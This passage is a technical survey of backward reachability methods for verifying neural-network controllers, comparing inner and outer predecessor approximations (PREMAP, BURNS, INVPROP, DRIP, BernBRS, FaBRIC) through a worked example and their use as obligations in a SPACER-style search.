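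The preimage of a set of outputs, meaning all the inputs that produce them, can be disconnected. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to imitate the parabola x²/20 on inputs from −20 to 20. They found that the inputs giving outputs between 100 and 105 form two intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48]. (On the true parabola, the intervals would be near −45 and 45.) No convex region inside the preimage can contain both intervals, so a search that expands a region around one found state must also find a state in the other interval to cover the whole preimage.

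To save work, Forets and Schilling suggest following only one piece backward at each layer and going back to try another if that piece turns out to be empty. In their experiments with wide layers, most pieces were empty. Starting from a state s found by a solver avoids this problem, because the statuses at s identify a piece that contains at least s.

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm moves through the input space from one linear region to its neighbours. It starts in one region and solves linear programs to find which half-spaces form its faces. It then uses a rule they prove to determine how the neuron statuses change across each face. The algorithm repeats this for each new region until it has covered the input set. A random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons each had 166 linear regions, out of about a million possible combinations of neuron statuses.

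Earlier exact methods process a network layer by layer and give no usable result until they finish. The marching algorithm can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region. It found unsafe inputs to ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, faster than a leading layer-by-layer method. The largest example was a system that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images and has about 100,000 linear regions. Even a network with a few hundred neurons can have between 100,000 and a million regions in the input set of interest, and Vincent and Schwager know of no accurate way to estimate the number without enumerating them.

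Marching could also be used for predecessor generalisation. The algorithm would start in the linear region that contains s, enter only those neighbours that contain further predecessors of q, and stop when it had collected enough. It could reach every predecessor if they formed a connected set. They always do if q is connected and the closed loop is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous, maps no two states to the same next state and has a continuous inverse. The worked example has this property because the next state always increases with the current one. Vincent and Schwager were surprised to find it in several trained networks, and it made one of their computations 16 times faster.

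Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, describe all the pieces with one hybrid zonotope. A zonotope is the set of points c + Gξ, where each entry of the vector ξ ranges from −1 to 1. A hybrid zonotope also has variables that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect the variables, so a short description can represent a union of exponentially many polytopes. For a linear plant, they give a formula for the exact predecessor set. Each step back in time adds four continuous variables, one two-valued variable and three equations per neuron.

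The description is quick to write down, but checking whether the set is empty or contains an initial state requires solving a mixed-integer linear program. For 192 neurons and 50 control steps, that program would have at least 9,600 binary variables. The method keeps the next state and the status of every neuron as extra variables in the formula, rather than eliminating the next state. If SPACER used hybrid zonotopes as obligations, they would grow with every step back, and its solver calls would become as large as those of the unrolled methods that IC3 was designed to avoid.

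### Running the network instead of inverting it

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) searches backward from collisions without computing the preimage of any network. ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its early prototype replaced a very large lookup table with 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, one of these networks selects a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is used.

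For a fixed advisory, the motion of both aircraft is linear in eight variables, and multiplication by a single matrix takes a polytope of states back by one second. To handle the networks, Bak and Tran quantise the state, meaning that they round it to a grid before passing it to the network. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advisory, and running the network once per cell is enough to find it. The search proceeds as follows:

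1. Divide the collision states into cells and pair each cell with each advisory that could have come last.
2. Map the cell back by one second under that advisory, which gives a polytope P.
3. List the grid cells that P meets. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the corresponding network on these cells.
4. If every cell produces the required advisory, keep P whole. Otherwise, keep only the parts of P in the cells that do.
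5. Repeat from step 2 with the polytopes that remain, until none are left or one of them meets the initial states, in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart.

Step 4 widens predecessors across as many grid cells as the networks' outputs allow. It works for networks of any size and type because the algorithm only evaluates the network.

Rounding changes the system, however, so the computed predecessor set can include states that don't belong in it and miss states that do. In the worked example, suppose the cells are 0.5 wide and the network receives the midpoint of the cell containing x. On the cell from 2.5 to 3, it computes u(2.75) = 1.75, so x/2 + 1.75 ≥ 3 holds for the whole cell. The state 2.6 therefore counts as a predecessor of the bad states, although in the original system it moves only to 2.9. With cells of width 0.25, the predecessor set shrinks to [2.75, 3]. This set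 omits 2.7, although 2.7 moves to 3.05 in the original system. In general, the quantised predecessor set is therefore neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the true one.

Bak and Tran therefore replay each counterexample on the original system. If the original system is safe from that starting state, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a real counterexample or with a proof that the quantised system is safe. The safety proof does not carry over to the original system.

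The search began with a coarse grid that divided the collision states into 1,267,200 cases. It usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original networks failed on it too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's straight path when the system steered it back into a collision. This happened under favourable assumptions, with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that never changes course.

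When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the quantised system safe in about 32 minutes, checking 3.7 million cases on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds from 950 to 1,000, they again found a collision in the original system, at 964.1 feet per second. Random simulation would probably have missed it. In 150 million simulated encounters of the same type that began with the aircraft at different altitudes, no collision occurred at an own speed above 343 feet per second.

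An earlier forward analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor-hours. With the same fixed speeds, the backward search took 60.6 seconds on the larger networks, or at most about two processor-hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the backward search's advantage, because the forward method's guarantee covers the unrounded networks.

The rounded state in this problem has only five variables. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this approach would be far harder for the quadrotor's twelve. The search also has no frames for identifying which predecessors are near the initial states, and it must follow every branch until it ends.

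### Regions that span many linear regions

Linear relaxation can produce a region of predecessors without fixing the status of any neuron. Let g(x) ≥ 0 be a condition on the network's output, and suppose a verifier has computed a linear lower bound a·x + b ≤ g(x) that is valid on a box of inputs. Wherever a·x + b ≥ 0 inside the box, g(x) ≥ 0 also holds. The part of the half-space a·x + b ≥ 0 inside the box is therefore an inner approximation of the preimage, and the bound proves this. If the target has several faces, the method computes one bound for each and intersects the half-spaces.

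*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm of the same name based on this idea. With upper bounds instead of lower ones, the algorithm produces outer approximations. The paper applies it to networks on their own, for example to find the inputs for which a controller selects a particular action. The idea extends directly to the closed loop when the plant is affine, because each condition on the next state is then a linear condition on the current state and the command.

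In the worked example, g(x) is x' − 3. The relaxation on the domain [0, 3] already gave x' ≥ x/2 + α(x − 1) for any slope α between 0 and 1, so the certified region is

x/2 + α(x − 1) ≥ 3, or x ≥ (3 + α)/(1/2 + α).

With α = 1, this is x ≥ 8/3, the exact predecessor set. With α = 0, it is x ≥ 6, which lies entirely outside the domain. All these bounds are correct, but most are useless for this purpose because every slope below 3/4 gives an empty region.

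PREMAP tunes the slopes to increase the volume of the region, whereas verifiers normally tune them to raise the lowest value that the bound takes anywhere in the box. In the example, the usual objective would select α = 0 and an empty region, because the lowest value of x/2 + α(x − 1) on [0, 3] is −α, at x = 0. To tune for volume, PREMAP draws random points from the box and uses a smooth approximation of the number that satisfy all the bounds, since the count itself has no useful gradient. The approximation also improves when a bound that is still negative moves closer to zero, so in the example the tuning raises the slope from 0 towards 1 even while the region is empty. The random points only guide the tuning, so the final bounds are valid whichever points PREMAP draws.

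A single polytope rarely covers much of the preimage of a larger network, so PREMAP divides the box and computes new bounds for each part. It divides the part with the greatest estimated volume of missing preimage, either by halving it along one input or by splitting on whether a neuron is active. In the worked example, halving the domain [0, 3] at 1.5 is enough to give the exact answer. The neuron is active everywhere on the upper half, so PREMAP has no slope to choose for the bound there.

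For some small networks, Zhang and colleagues could compare PREMAP with an exact method that Matoba and Fleuret published in 2020. On a network with 20 hidden neurons that assigns cars to parking areas, the exact method took 3,175 seconds on average and returned 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden neurons, the exact method took 6,363 seconds and returned 131 polytopes, while PREMAP covered 90.8% with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds.

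The exact method could not handle the larger controllers in the next table. PREMAP stopped when its estimated coverage reached 75%. The range in the third column is the part of the input box that Zhang and colleagues varied.

| Controller | Hidden neurons | Range of one input | Polytopes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 2 × 64 | −2 to −1 | 25 | 13 |
| Cart and pole | 2 × 64 | −2 to 0 | 66 | 31 |
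| Lunar lander | 2 × 64 | −1 to 0 | 18 | 14 |
| Lunar lander | 2 × 64 | −4 to 0 | 97 | 76 |
| Aircraft formation (Dubins rejoin) | 2 × 256 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 183 |
| Aircraft formation (Dubins rejoin) | 2 × 256 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 590 |

The number of polytopes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the input box. For the largest controller, it also rises steeply as the target coverage approaches 100%.

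Splitting the input box usually works better than splitting on neurons when there are few inputs, because one cut can determine the status of many neurons. In a separate test on a smaller box, the formation controller needed two polytopes with input splitting and 226 with neuron splitting. Neuron splitting is necessary for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) improves the neuron-splitting version. Fixing the status of a neuron restricts the values that earlier layers and the input can take, and the new version uses this to tighten the bounds there. It also draws new random points when a part contains too few, and prioritises splitting the neurons whose relaxation causes the most uncertainty in the output. On the lunar lander, the old version had reached 57% coverage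 at the ten-minute limit, while the new one reached the 75% target in 37 seconds. On the formation controller, the new version still covered only 21% after ten minutes, up from 0%. For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, it completed 185 of 342 difficult cases, up from 54.

Björklund and colleagues also skip any part that contains no random point. This is safe because an inner approximation remains valid when part of it is left out. Skipping parts would also help in a SPACER-style search, which needs only one good region around a found state. Covering 75% of the preimage is harder than finding one such region, so the times in the table are probably longer than a single widening step would take.

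However, PREMAP does not guarantee that its region contains a given state s. If a neuron lowers g, the bound uses the chord above the ReLU, and the relaxation error can make the bound negative at s even though g(s) is positive. One remedy is to compute the bound on a smaller box around s. The relaxation error vanishes as the box shrinks, so if g(s) is strictly positive, a small enough box yields a region that contains s.

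If the box depends on s, however, there are infinitely many possible regions, and the projection is no longer finite. The search could then, like GPDR, produce new obligations forever without completing a frame. Splitting on neuron statuses avoids this, because the bound becomes exact once every neuron's status is fixed. Zhang and colleagues use that fact to prove that PREMAP with neuron splitting can always decide whether a given share of the inputs satisfies a property. With input splitting, they prove only that a positive answer is correct.

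### Several steps at once

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) computes inner approximations of the set of states that reach a target set after several steps. The target in the paper is a goal that a robot should reach, but the same computation applies to bad states. The algorithm first simulates the system from sampled states until it finds one that ends in the target after t steps. It then solves a mixed-integer linear program to find the nearest state to that sample that can end outside the target. All closer states must end inside the target, and they form a ball around the sample. With the distance measure used in the paper's experiment, the ball is a box with equal sides.

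In the worked example, the nearest state to 2.8 that avoids the bad states lies just below 8/3, about 0.133 away, so the ball around 2.8 is the interval from 8/3 to about 2.933. The ball always contains the found state, whereas a region from linear relaxation may not. But the balls are boxes, and finitely many boxes cannot fill a region with a slanted side, so this method is not a finite projection either.

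Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a robot that moves in a plane at constant speed. A network with three layers of 10 neurons chooses the robot's heading. The table lists the estimated share of the true predecessor set that the balls cover after one, four and seven steps back, and the total time for all seven steps.

| Samples per step | 1 step | 4 steps | 7 steps | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
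| 5 | 34% | 23% | 34% | 3.1 |
| 15 | 85% | 75% | 64% | 8.5 |
| 25 | 96% | 81% | 80% | 13.2 |

The mixed-integer program for step t contains t copies of the network and the plant, and the seventh step took more than half of the total solving time. A method modelled on SPACER would need only the one-step program, since each region would become the target of a new obligation. The programs would be smaller but the results less precise, because each new region would have to lead entirely into the previous inner approximation, and states missing from that approximation could not serve as targets.

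### States that may or must reach a bad set

The robot's motion involves sines and cosines, which a mixed-integer linear program cannot express. BURNS replaces them with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, so the program allows a range of next states where the real system has only one. A set therefore has two kinds of predecessor. A state *may* reach the set if at least one of its allowed next states lies in it, and *must* reach the set if all of them do.

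The two sets differ in the windy version of the worked example, where gusts reach up to 0.1. The predecessor set found there, x ≥ 2.6, contains the states that may reach x ≥ 3. The states that must reach x ≥ 3 are those whose lowest possible next state, 3x/2 − 1.1, is at least 3, which means x is at least about 2.733.

A counterexample is a single run, so one sequence of gusts that leads to a bad state is enough. If a run can reach 2.65, the system is unsafe, because a gust of +0.1 then moves it to 3.075. For real disturbances, predecessor generalisation should therefore look for states that may reach the target.

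The answer is different if the range of 0.1 comes from the verifier's own bounds on a complicated plant. The true next state from 2.65 is then a single unknown number between 2.875 and 3.075. It might not be bad, so a counterexample through 2.65 could be false. Only states from 2.733 upward are certain to lead to a bad state, so the region must contain only those. Sidrane and Tumova's claim that an outer approximation of the motion gives an inner approximation of the predecessors is correct only if "predecessors" means states that must reach the target, which is the meaning their optimisation enforces.

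When both kinds of uncertainty are present, a sound region contains the states x for which

some disturbance w exists such that, for every error e within the verifier's bounds, the next state lies in q.

A simple way to find such a region is to fix the disturbance at the value from the solver's step and compute a lower bound as before. In the step from 2.7 to 3.1, the gust was 0.05. With the gust fixed at that value and no approximation error, the region is 3x/2 − 0.95 ≥ 3, or x ≥ 2.633. It contains the state the solver found and most of the states that may reach the bad set. Fixing the gust at its most harmful value, 0.1, gives all of them.

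Treating the wind as an approximation error would also be sound for counterexamples, since every state that must reach the bad set also may reach it. But the states between 2.6 and 2.733 would not belong to any region. A solver could keep returning states from that gap, and the search could not widen them.

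## Enclosing every state that could lead to a bad one

An outer approximation of the predecessor set contains every state from which one step can lead into the target. A single polytope can enclose all of these states, even if they lie in hundreds of linear regions, but it usually contains other states as well. Several groups compute outer approximations to prove that a controller avoids an obstacle. An inner approximation could not prove this, because it might miss some of the states that lead to a collision.

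### Bounding predecessors without inverting the network

A ReLU that outputs zero could have had any input from zero downward, so working backward through a network can produce an unbounded set. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, avoid this by applying ordinary forward bounds to a region that is certain to contain all the predecessors. For a linear plant, their method has three steps:

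1. Ignore the network and allow any command within the actuator's limits. For each state variable, solve two linear programs to find the lowest and highest values from which some command leads into the target. These values define a box.
2. Compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output over this box.
3. Solve the linear programs again, this time requiring the command to lie between the two bounds. The resulting box still contains every predecessor and is usually smaller.

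Suppose the actuator in the worked example can deliver any command from 0 to 3. Command 3 would take any state in the domain to a bad state, so the first box is the whole domain, [0, 3]. Over this box, the chord gives the upper bound x' ≤ 7x/6. A predecessor of the bad states must therefore satisfy 7x/6 ≥ 3, so x is at least 18/7 (about 2.571). The true boundary is 8/3 (about 2.667). If the actuator could deliver at most 2, the first box would be [2, 3]. The neuron is active everywhere in that box, so the second linear program would give 8/3 exactly.

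Rober and colleagues tested several versions on a double integrator, a system whose state is a position and a velocity and whose command changes the velocity. The controller had two hidden layers of five neurons. They measured the error five steps back as the excess area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around the true set. The basic version, BReach-LP, had an error of 24.5. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) had already added a refinement pass that removed 88% of the error but took 2.5 times as long. The newer HyBReach-LP includes the additional constraints in the first pass. Its error was 4.68, and it ran in 0.84 seconds, about the same time as the basic version.

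Splitting the first box into cells also tightens the bounds. Rober and colleagues draw random states, put a second box around those that reach the target, and split the parts of the first box farthest from the second. Splitting inside the second box would not help, because the final box has to contain it anyway. On a quadrotor model with six state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, uniform splitting needed five parts per variable, or 15,625 cells, and took 1,365 seconds. Guided splitting proved the same property in 28 seconds with at most 750 cells.

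Backward analysis can also succeed where forward analysis fails. In another test, a ground robot approaches an obstacle and passes it on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. A forward method that keeps one convex set per step has to include the space between the two paths, where the obstacle stands. The backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and contained none of the initial states, which proved the robot safe.

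For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues solve mixed-integer programs with piecewise-linear bounds, as BURNS does. On a nonlinear version of the robot, the backward sets extended unexpectedly far to the right of the obstacle because the network represented the heading as an angle from 0 to 2π. The correct output was close to 0 just above the horizontal axis and close to 2π just below it, both pointing right. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it had to output π, which sent the robot left into the obstacle. Simulations from states in the first backward set confirmed the collisions. The test's initial states lay on the other side, so the robot was still safe from there.

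Hybrid zonotopes are an alternative to boxes for nonlinear plants. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) gives formulas for outer approximations in this form and a procedure for tightening them.

### Repeating the bounds on a smaller domain

Since the third step returns a smaller region, the verifier can compute new bounds there and repeat the process. Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, build an algorithm of the same name on this idea. Let the target be the polytope A_T x' ≤ b_T, and let D be a region that contains all its predecessors. Bound propagation over D gives a matrix M and a vector n such that

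Mx + n ≤ A_T x' for every x in D.

A predecessor also satisfies A_T x' ≤ b_T, and therefore Mx + n ≤ b_T. Intersecting D with these half-spaces gives a region that is no larger and still contains every predecessor. Each repetition gives a region contained in the previous one.

In the worked example, the second pass covers [18/7, 3]. The neuron's input x − 1 now lies between 11/7 and 2, so the neuron is active and the relaxation is exact. The condition 3x/2 − 1 ≥ 3 gives x ≥ 8/3, the true boundary.

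Convergence can also take longer. If the target is x ≥ 0.4, the true predecessors in the domain are [0.8, 3]. Successive passes put the lower end at 0.343, 0.525, 0.630 and 0.693. The lower end approaches 0.8 but never reaches it, because the interval always includes the state 1, where the neuron changes status.

DRIP also replaces boxes with polytopes. It takes the directions of the new faces from the faces of the target, which avoids many of the linear programs. To compute bounds over a polytope instead of a box around it, DRIP writes each state as a weighted average of the polytope's vertices. On the same double integrator, five steps back, its error was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's, with a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds. On the linear ground robot, DRIP proved safety using 15 passes with the obstacle divided into four cells, a quarter as many cells as Rober's methods had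 used.

But the polytopes can become complicated. In two dimensions, with five passes per step, a polytope can have up to 24 faces after one step back, 124 after two and 624 after three. The number of vertices can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Everett and colleagues suggest replacing the polytope with a simpler one that contains it when this becomes a problem, though they didn't need to in their experiments. DRIP assumes an affine plant, but its successor, DRiPy, does not.

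### Using the target to tighten neuron bounds

Ordinary bound propagation computes a neuron's range from the input region alone. In a backward analysis that region is initially very large, so the ranges are loose. But the analysis also requires the output to lie in the target. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, an algorithm that uses this constraint to tighten the range of every neuron.

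Let the target be Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, where f is the network, possibly combined with the plant. To find a half-space that contains all the predecessors, the algorithm chooses a direction c and looks for a lower bound on c·x over them. It moves the output constraint into the objective with a vector of dual variables, γ:

maximise over γ ≥ 0 the minimum over x in the domain of c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d).

At a true predecessor, the added term is zero or negative, so the inner minimum is never greater than the smallest c·x among the predecessors. Every γ ≥ 0 therefore gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent can search for a γ that makes it tighter. Setting γ to zero removes the output constraint and gives ordinary bound propagation.

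For the lower end of the predecessor set in the worked example, the objective is x + γ(3 − x'). Replacing x' with its upper bound 7x/6 gives

3γ + (1 − 7γ/6)x.

With γ = 0, the minimum over [0, 3] is 0, which adds nothing to the known range of x. With γ = 6/7, x cancels out and the bound is 18/7, as before. Larger values of γ weaken the bound. INVPROP can then apply the same calculation to the neuron's input, x − 1, which gives a lower bound of 11/7. This is positive, so the neuron must be active at every predecessor, and the next calculation raises the lower bound on x to 8/3.

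In a deeper network, the output constraint makes the range of an early neuron depend on the ranges of later ones, so INVPROP has to pass through the layers repeatedly. For the double integrator ten steps back, the repeated passes reduced the volume of the computed set by about four orders of magnitude. The final set had 1.46 times the volume of the true one and took 17.9 seconds to compute. ReBReach-LP, the refined version from Rober's earlier paper, took 42.9 seconds and returned a set 4,021 times too large. Kotha and colleagues left DRIP out of the comparison because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps.

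They also computed a box around the positions from which the six-variable quadrotor could hit an obstacle in one step.

| Method | Parts | Volume of the box | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP | 1 | 64 | 11.8 |
| ReBReach-LP | 15,625 | 0.064 | 662 |
| INVPROP | 1 | 0.0000249 | 214 |

The volumes in the last two rows differ by a factor of about 2,570, although the paper's text gives 257.

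For each obligation, SPACER checks whether any step leads from the previous frame into q. An outer approximation can also rule such a step out, because none exists if the outer set of predecessors within that frame is empty. For example, the bound x ≥ 18/7 excludes all of [0, 1], so no step from the initial states reaches x ≥ 3. Kotha and colleagues tested a similar use of output constraints on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons. Of 116 difficult cases, α,β-CROWN proved 48 within five minutes each, and with INVPROP added it proved six more.

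INVPROP still requires a lot of computation for large problems. If it tightens the bounds on every layer, its running time grows quadratically with the network's depth, while that of ordinary bound propagation grows linearly. Kotha and colleagues expect it to work best for boxes when there are many state variables, because closely fitting a rounder shape would take too many half-spaces.

### Inner and outer sets from the same bounds

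*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes inner and outer approximations together for networks whose neurons use learned polynomials instead of ReLUs. The algorithm writes each polynomial in Bernstein form, a weighted sum of standard polynomials on an interval. On that interval, the polynomial's value stays between its smallest and largest weights, so the algorithm can bound a neuron's output without searching for its extremes.

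For each neuron, BernBRS uses two parallel lines as bounds. The resulting bounds on the whole network, L(x) and U(x), are then also parallel. If the target is Hf(x) ≤ h, every input with U(x) ≤ h belongs to the inner set. The outer set contains the inputs with L(x) ≤ h. A ReLU also permits such a pair of lines. On [0, 3] in the worked example, they give

7x/6 − 2/3 ≤ x' ≤ 7x/6.

The outer set starts at 18/7, while the inner set would start at 22/7, which is outside the domain. On [18/7, 3], both bounds are exact and the two sets coincide.

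The distance between L and U is a sum with one term per neuron, so BernBRS can estimate which split will reduce it most. It also propagates the target backward through the layers to narrow the neurons' ranges. With many inputs, almost all of a neuron's values fall in a small part of its possible range. BernBRS can restrict several neurons to their usual ranges at once and handle the rare exceptions separately. Splitting p neurons this way creates at most 2p + 1 cases instead of 3^p.

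Albool and Shoukry tested the algorithm on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. They chose targets that contained about half of each input box. Averaged over three images per network, the inner sets covered between 2% and 85% of the true set, and the outer sets were between 1.1 and 2 times its size. For some of the largest networks the factor was 2, which means that the outer set was practically the whole box. As a baseline, they rebuilt the method of Rober and colleagues for Bernstein layers and gave it a similar amount of time. It found no inner set in 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105 of them. They did not compare BernBRS with INVPROP or PREMAP because both require ReLU networks.

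Their closed-loop test used HalfCheetah, a simulated legged robot with 17 state variables. The controller had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. They linearised the simulator along recorded runs and combined up to 20 time steps, or one second, into a single network of 40 layers. The robot fell in eight of 50 runs. For five of these falls, BernBRS computed which nearby earlier states would also lead to a fall and which would not. These guarantees apply only to the linearised model, so Albool and Shoukry also used the original simulator to replay states certified to lead to a fall.

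### Proofs that rely on the outer sets

Plain backward reachability proves safety directly from the outer sets. For each number of steps from 1 to T, the analysis computes a set containing every state that can reach a bad one in that many steps. If none of these sets contains an initial state, and no initial state is bad, the system is safe for T steps.

One backward step is sometimes enough to prove safety for unlimited time. If the outer set of predecessors lies entirely inside the bad set, no run that starts outside the bad set can ever enter it. This was the case for the quadrotor in Rober and colleagues' work and for the ground robot in DRIP. It is not the case in the worked example, where 2.8 is not bad but leads to a bad state.

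When Rober and colleagues trained a faulty controller that steered some runs into the obstacle, the outer sets expanded to include the initial states, so the method correctly did not certify it. A loose approximation could also prevent the method from certifying a safe controller.

The looseness also accumulates across steps. On the double integrator, some error remained even when Rober and colleagues split the box into a 100 by 100 grid. Some states could satisfy all the constraints by passing through the outer boxes of later steps while missing the true predecessor sets. Splitting the current box cannot remove this error because it is already present in the target.

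### Outer sets as obligations

In SPACER, the proof comes from the frames, and the obligations only direct the search. This reverses the advantages of inner and outer sets. Suppose p approximates the predecessors of q and SPACER makes p an obligation.

| Region p | If SPACER excludes all of p | If p contains an initial state |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | Other predecessors of q may remain | A real run leads into q |
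| Outer | No predecessor of q remains | There may be no such run |

Proofs of safety remain valid with either kind because SPACER checks every lemma separately, regardless of how the search found the obligation. An obligation with too many states can waste time or cause a false alarm, but it cannot make an unsafe system appear safe as long as the checks are correct.

The obligations matter much more for counterexamples, which are certain to be real only with inner regions. With outer regions, each step the solver finds is still real, but one step may not end where the next begins. A step may enter p at a harmless state, while the step that leads from p towards the bad states starts at a different state in p.

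Reachable states cause a particular problem:

1. Suppose p contains a harmless state r that some run reaches within i − 1 steps.
2. Every lemma in frame F_{i−1} must hold for all states reachable within i − 1 steps, so none can exclude r.
3. To meet the obligation (p, i − 1), SPACER has to exclude every state in p, including r.
4. It can therefore never meet this obligation. If it continues to search backward, it can eventually arrive at an initial state and report that the system is unsafe, although r never leads to a bad state.

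A harmless state that no run can reach doesn't create this difficulty, because SPACER can exclude it, and doing so may even help. The worked example shows both effects if the search uses the loose bound 7x/6 at every step without tightening it. The predecessors of x ≥ t then appear to be x ≥ 6t/7. SPACER is also assumed here to always add the weakest lemma, as in the earlier search that never ended. The table gives the strict upper bound on x in each frame.

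| Last frame | F_1 | F_2 | F_3 | F_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | | | |
| 2 | 2.571 | 3 | | |
| 3 | 2.204 | 2.571 | 3 | |
| 4 | 1.889 | 2.204 | 2.571 | 3 |

With exact predecessors, the thresholds approached 2 but never reached it. Here the error moves the threshold past 2, which has the same effect as lemma generalisation. From any state below 1.889, the next state is below 1.834, so the lemma x < 1.889 moves forward to F_2 and the search ends with a valid proof.

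Suppose that runs begin in [0, 1.9] instead of [0, 1]. The system is still safe, because every state below 2 moves downward or stays at 0. But the obligation x ≥ 1.889 contains the initial state 1.9, so SPACER reports a counterexample that doesn't exist. The same error led to a proof when runs began in [0, 1], but it causes a false alarm here because the reachable states are closer to the dangerous ones.

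Convex outer sets have a further problem when the true predecessors form separate pieces, because they also cover the space between the pieces. The network that Forets and Schilling trained to imitate a parabola had a preimage of two short intervals, near −79 and 70. The smallest interval containing both is about 152 wide, and roughly 96% of it lies outside the preimage. If a controller normally operates between two such pieces, the outer set includes the states it ordinarily reaches. Tightening the set cannot exclude those states unless the algorithm also splits it.

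### Dealing with false counterexamples

One remedy is to replay each suspected counterexample on the original system, as Bak and Tran did. From 1.9, the run continues to 1.85, 1.775 and 1.6625, so the alarm was false. But the replay clears only one initial state, and p may contain others that do fail. If disturbances such as wind affect the plant, one safe run also doesn't rule out a failure under different disturbances.

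Another remedy is to replace p with a smaller inner region around the state that the solver originally found, using the methods from the previous section. For nonlinear plants, Sidrane and Tumova provide such regions. Repeated tightening may also be enough. In the worked example, a second pass at each step makes the predecessor sets exact, so their thresholds stay above 2 and the sets never include 1.9. With the weakest lemmas, though, the search again runs forever, and a better lemma is needed, with its boundary between 1.9 and 2.

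Splitting p keeps all the predecessors but removes some of the harmless states between them. The verifier computes new bounds on each part and discards any part that has no predecessors. For example, cutting the parabola's input range at 0 separates the two intervals. Uniform splitting soon becomes impractical, since dividing each of twelve variables into five parts would give about 244 million cells. If q was an outer approximation, the algorithm may also have to refine q, because some of the harmless states lead into states that q should not include.

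SPACER could also treat the outer set p as a guess and first try to exclude all of it, which would deal with every predecessor of q in one obligation. If that failed, it would discard p and continue with an inner region around the solver's state, reporting a counterexample only from a chain of inner regions. Fan and colleagues' hardware checker similarly tests a language model's proposed regions before searching from them. Rober and colleagues, Kotha and colleagues, and Albool and Shoukry did not test their sets as obligations in a SPACER-style search, so it is unknown how often the guess would succeed on a real controller.

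## Combining backward search with forward reachability

An outer set of predecessors causes a false alarm when it contains harmless states that some run reaches. IC3 limits this problem by following a predecessor only if it lies in the frame for the previous step. Forward reachability tools compute similar sets, but their set for step i contains every state a run can be in after exactly i steps, while the frame F_i contains every state reachable within i steps. A numerical verifier could therefore use these forward sets to ignore predecessors that lie outside them.

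### Splitting the horizon

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, divide a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps, with F + B = T. Their method, FaBRIC, starts from the initial states and computes outer approximations of the reachable states for steps 0 to F. It also starts from the bad states and computes outer approximations of the states that may reach a bad one in 0 to B steps. The system avoids its bad states for all T steps if two conditions hold:

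- No forward set from step 0 to step F contains a bad state.
- The forward set at step F has no state in common with any of the backward sets.

Every run is in the forward set at step F, and no state in that set can lead to a bad state in the remaining B steps.

Each direction then accumulates approximation errors over fewer steps. In the worked example, suppose the forward analysis applies the loose bound x' ≤ 7x/6 at every step, which by itself can't prove safety for eight steps. Suppose also that repeated tightening makes the backward sets exact. The table compares five ways of splitting the eight steps.

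| Forward steps | Backward steps | Upper end of forward set | Lower end of backward sets | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 3.43 | 3 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 2.94 | 2.67 | No |
| 6 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.44 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 2.16 | 2.30 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 1.85 | 2.20 | Yes |

If the backward analysis used the loose bound too, no split would work. Each forward step would multiply the upper end by 7/6 and each backward step the lower end by 6/7, so only the total number of steps would matter. Splitting helps here because the backward sets are more precise. The dynamics also favour backward analysis near the fixed point 2, where a forward step increases any error by half and a backward step reduces it by a third. Forward analysis has the advantage below 1, where the state halves at every step.

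*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) outlined the strategy in January, two months before the full FaBRIC paper. It defined predecessors only as states that must reach the target. When there are disturbances, this is too narrow for bad states because it leaves out states that may reach one but don't have to. The optimisation problems in the outline already allowed any disturbance, so the mistake affected the definition but not the computed sets. FaBRIC defines both kinds of predecessor and uses the states that may reach a bad one.

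Its backward sets cover only states inside a chosen operating domain. They would miss a run that left the domain and then came back into the bad states, so the proof assumes that no run does this. In the published settings for one benchmark, a simplified car, the domain limits speed to between −1 and 1, but runs start at about 1.5, so one of these numbers is presumably a misprint.

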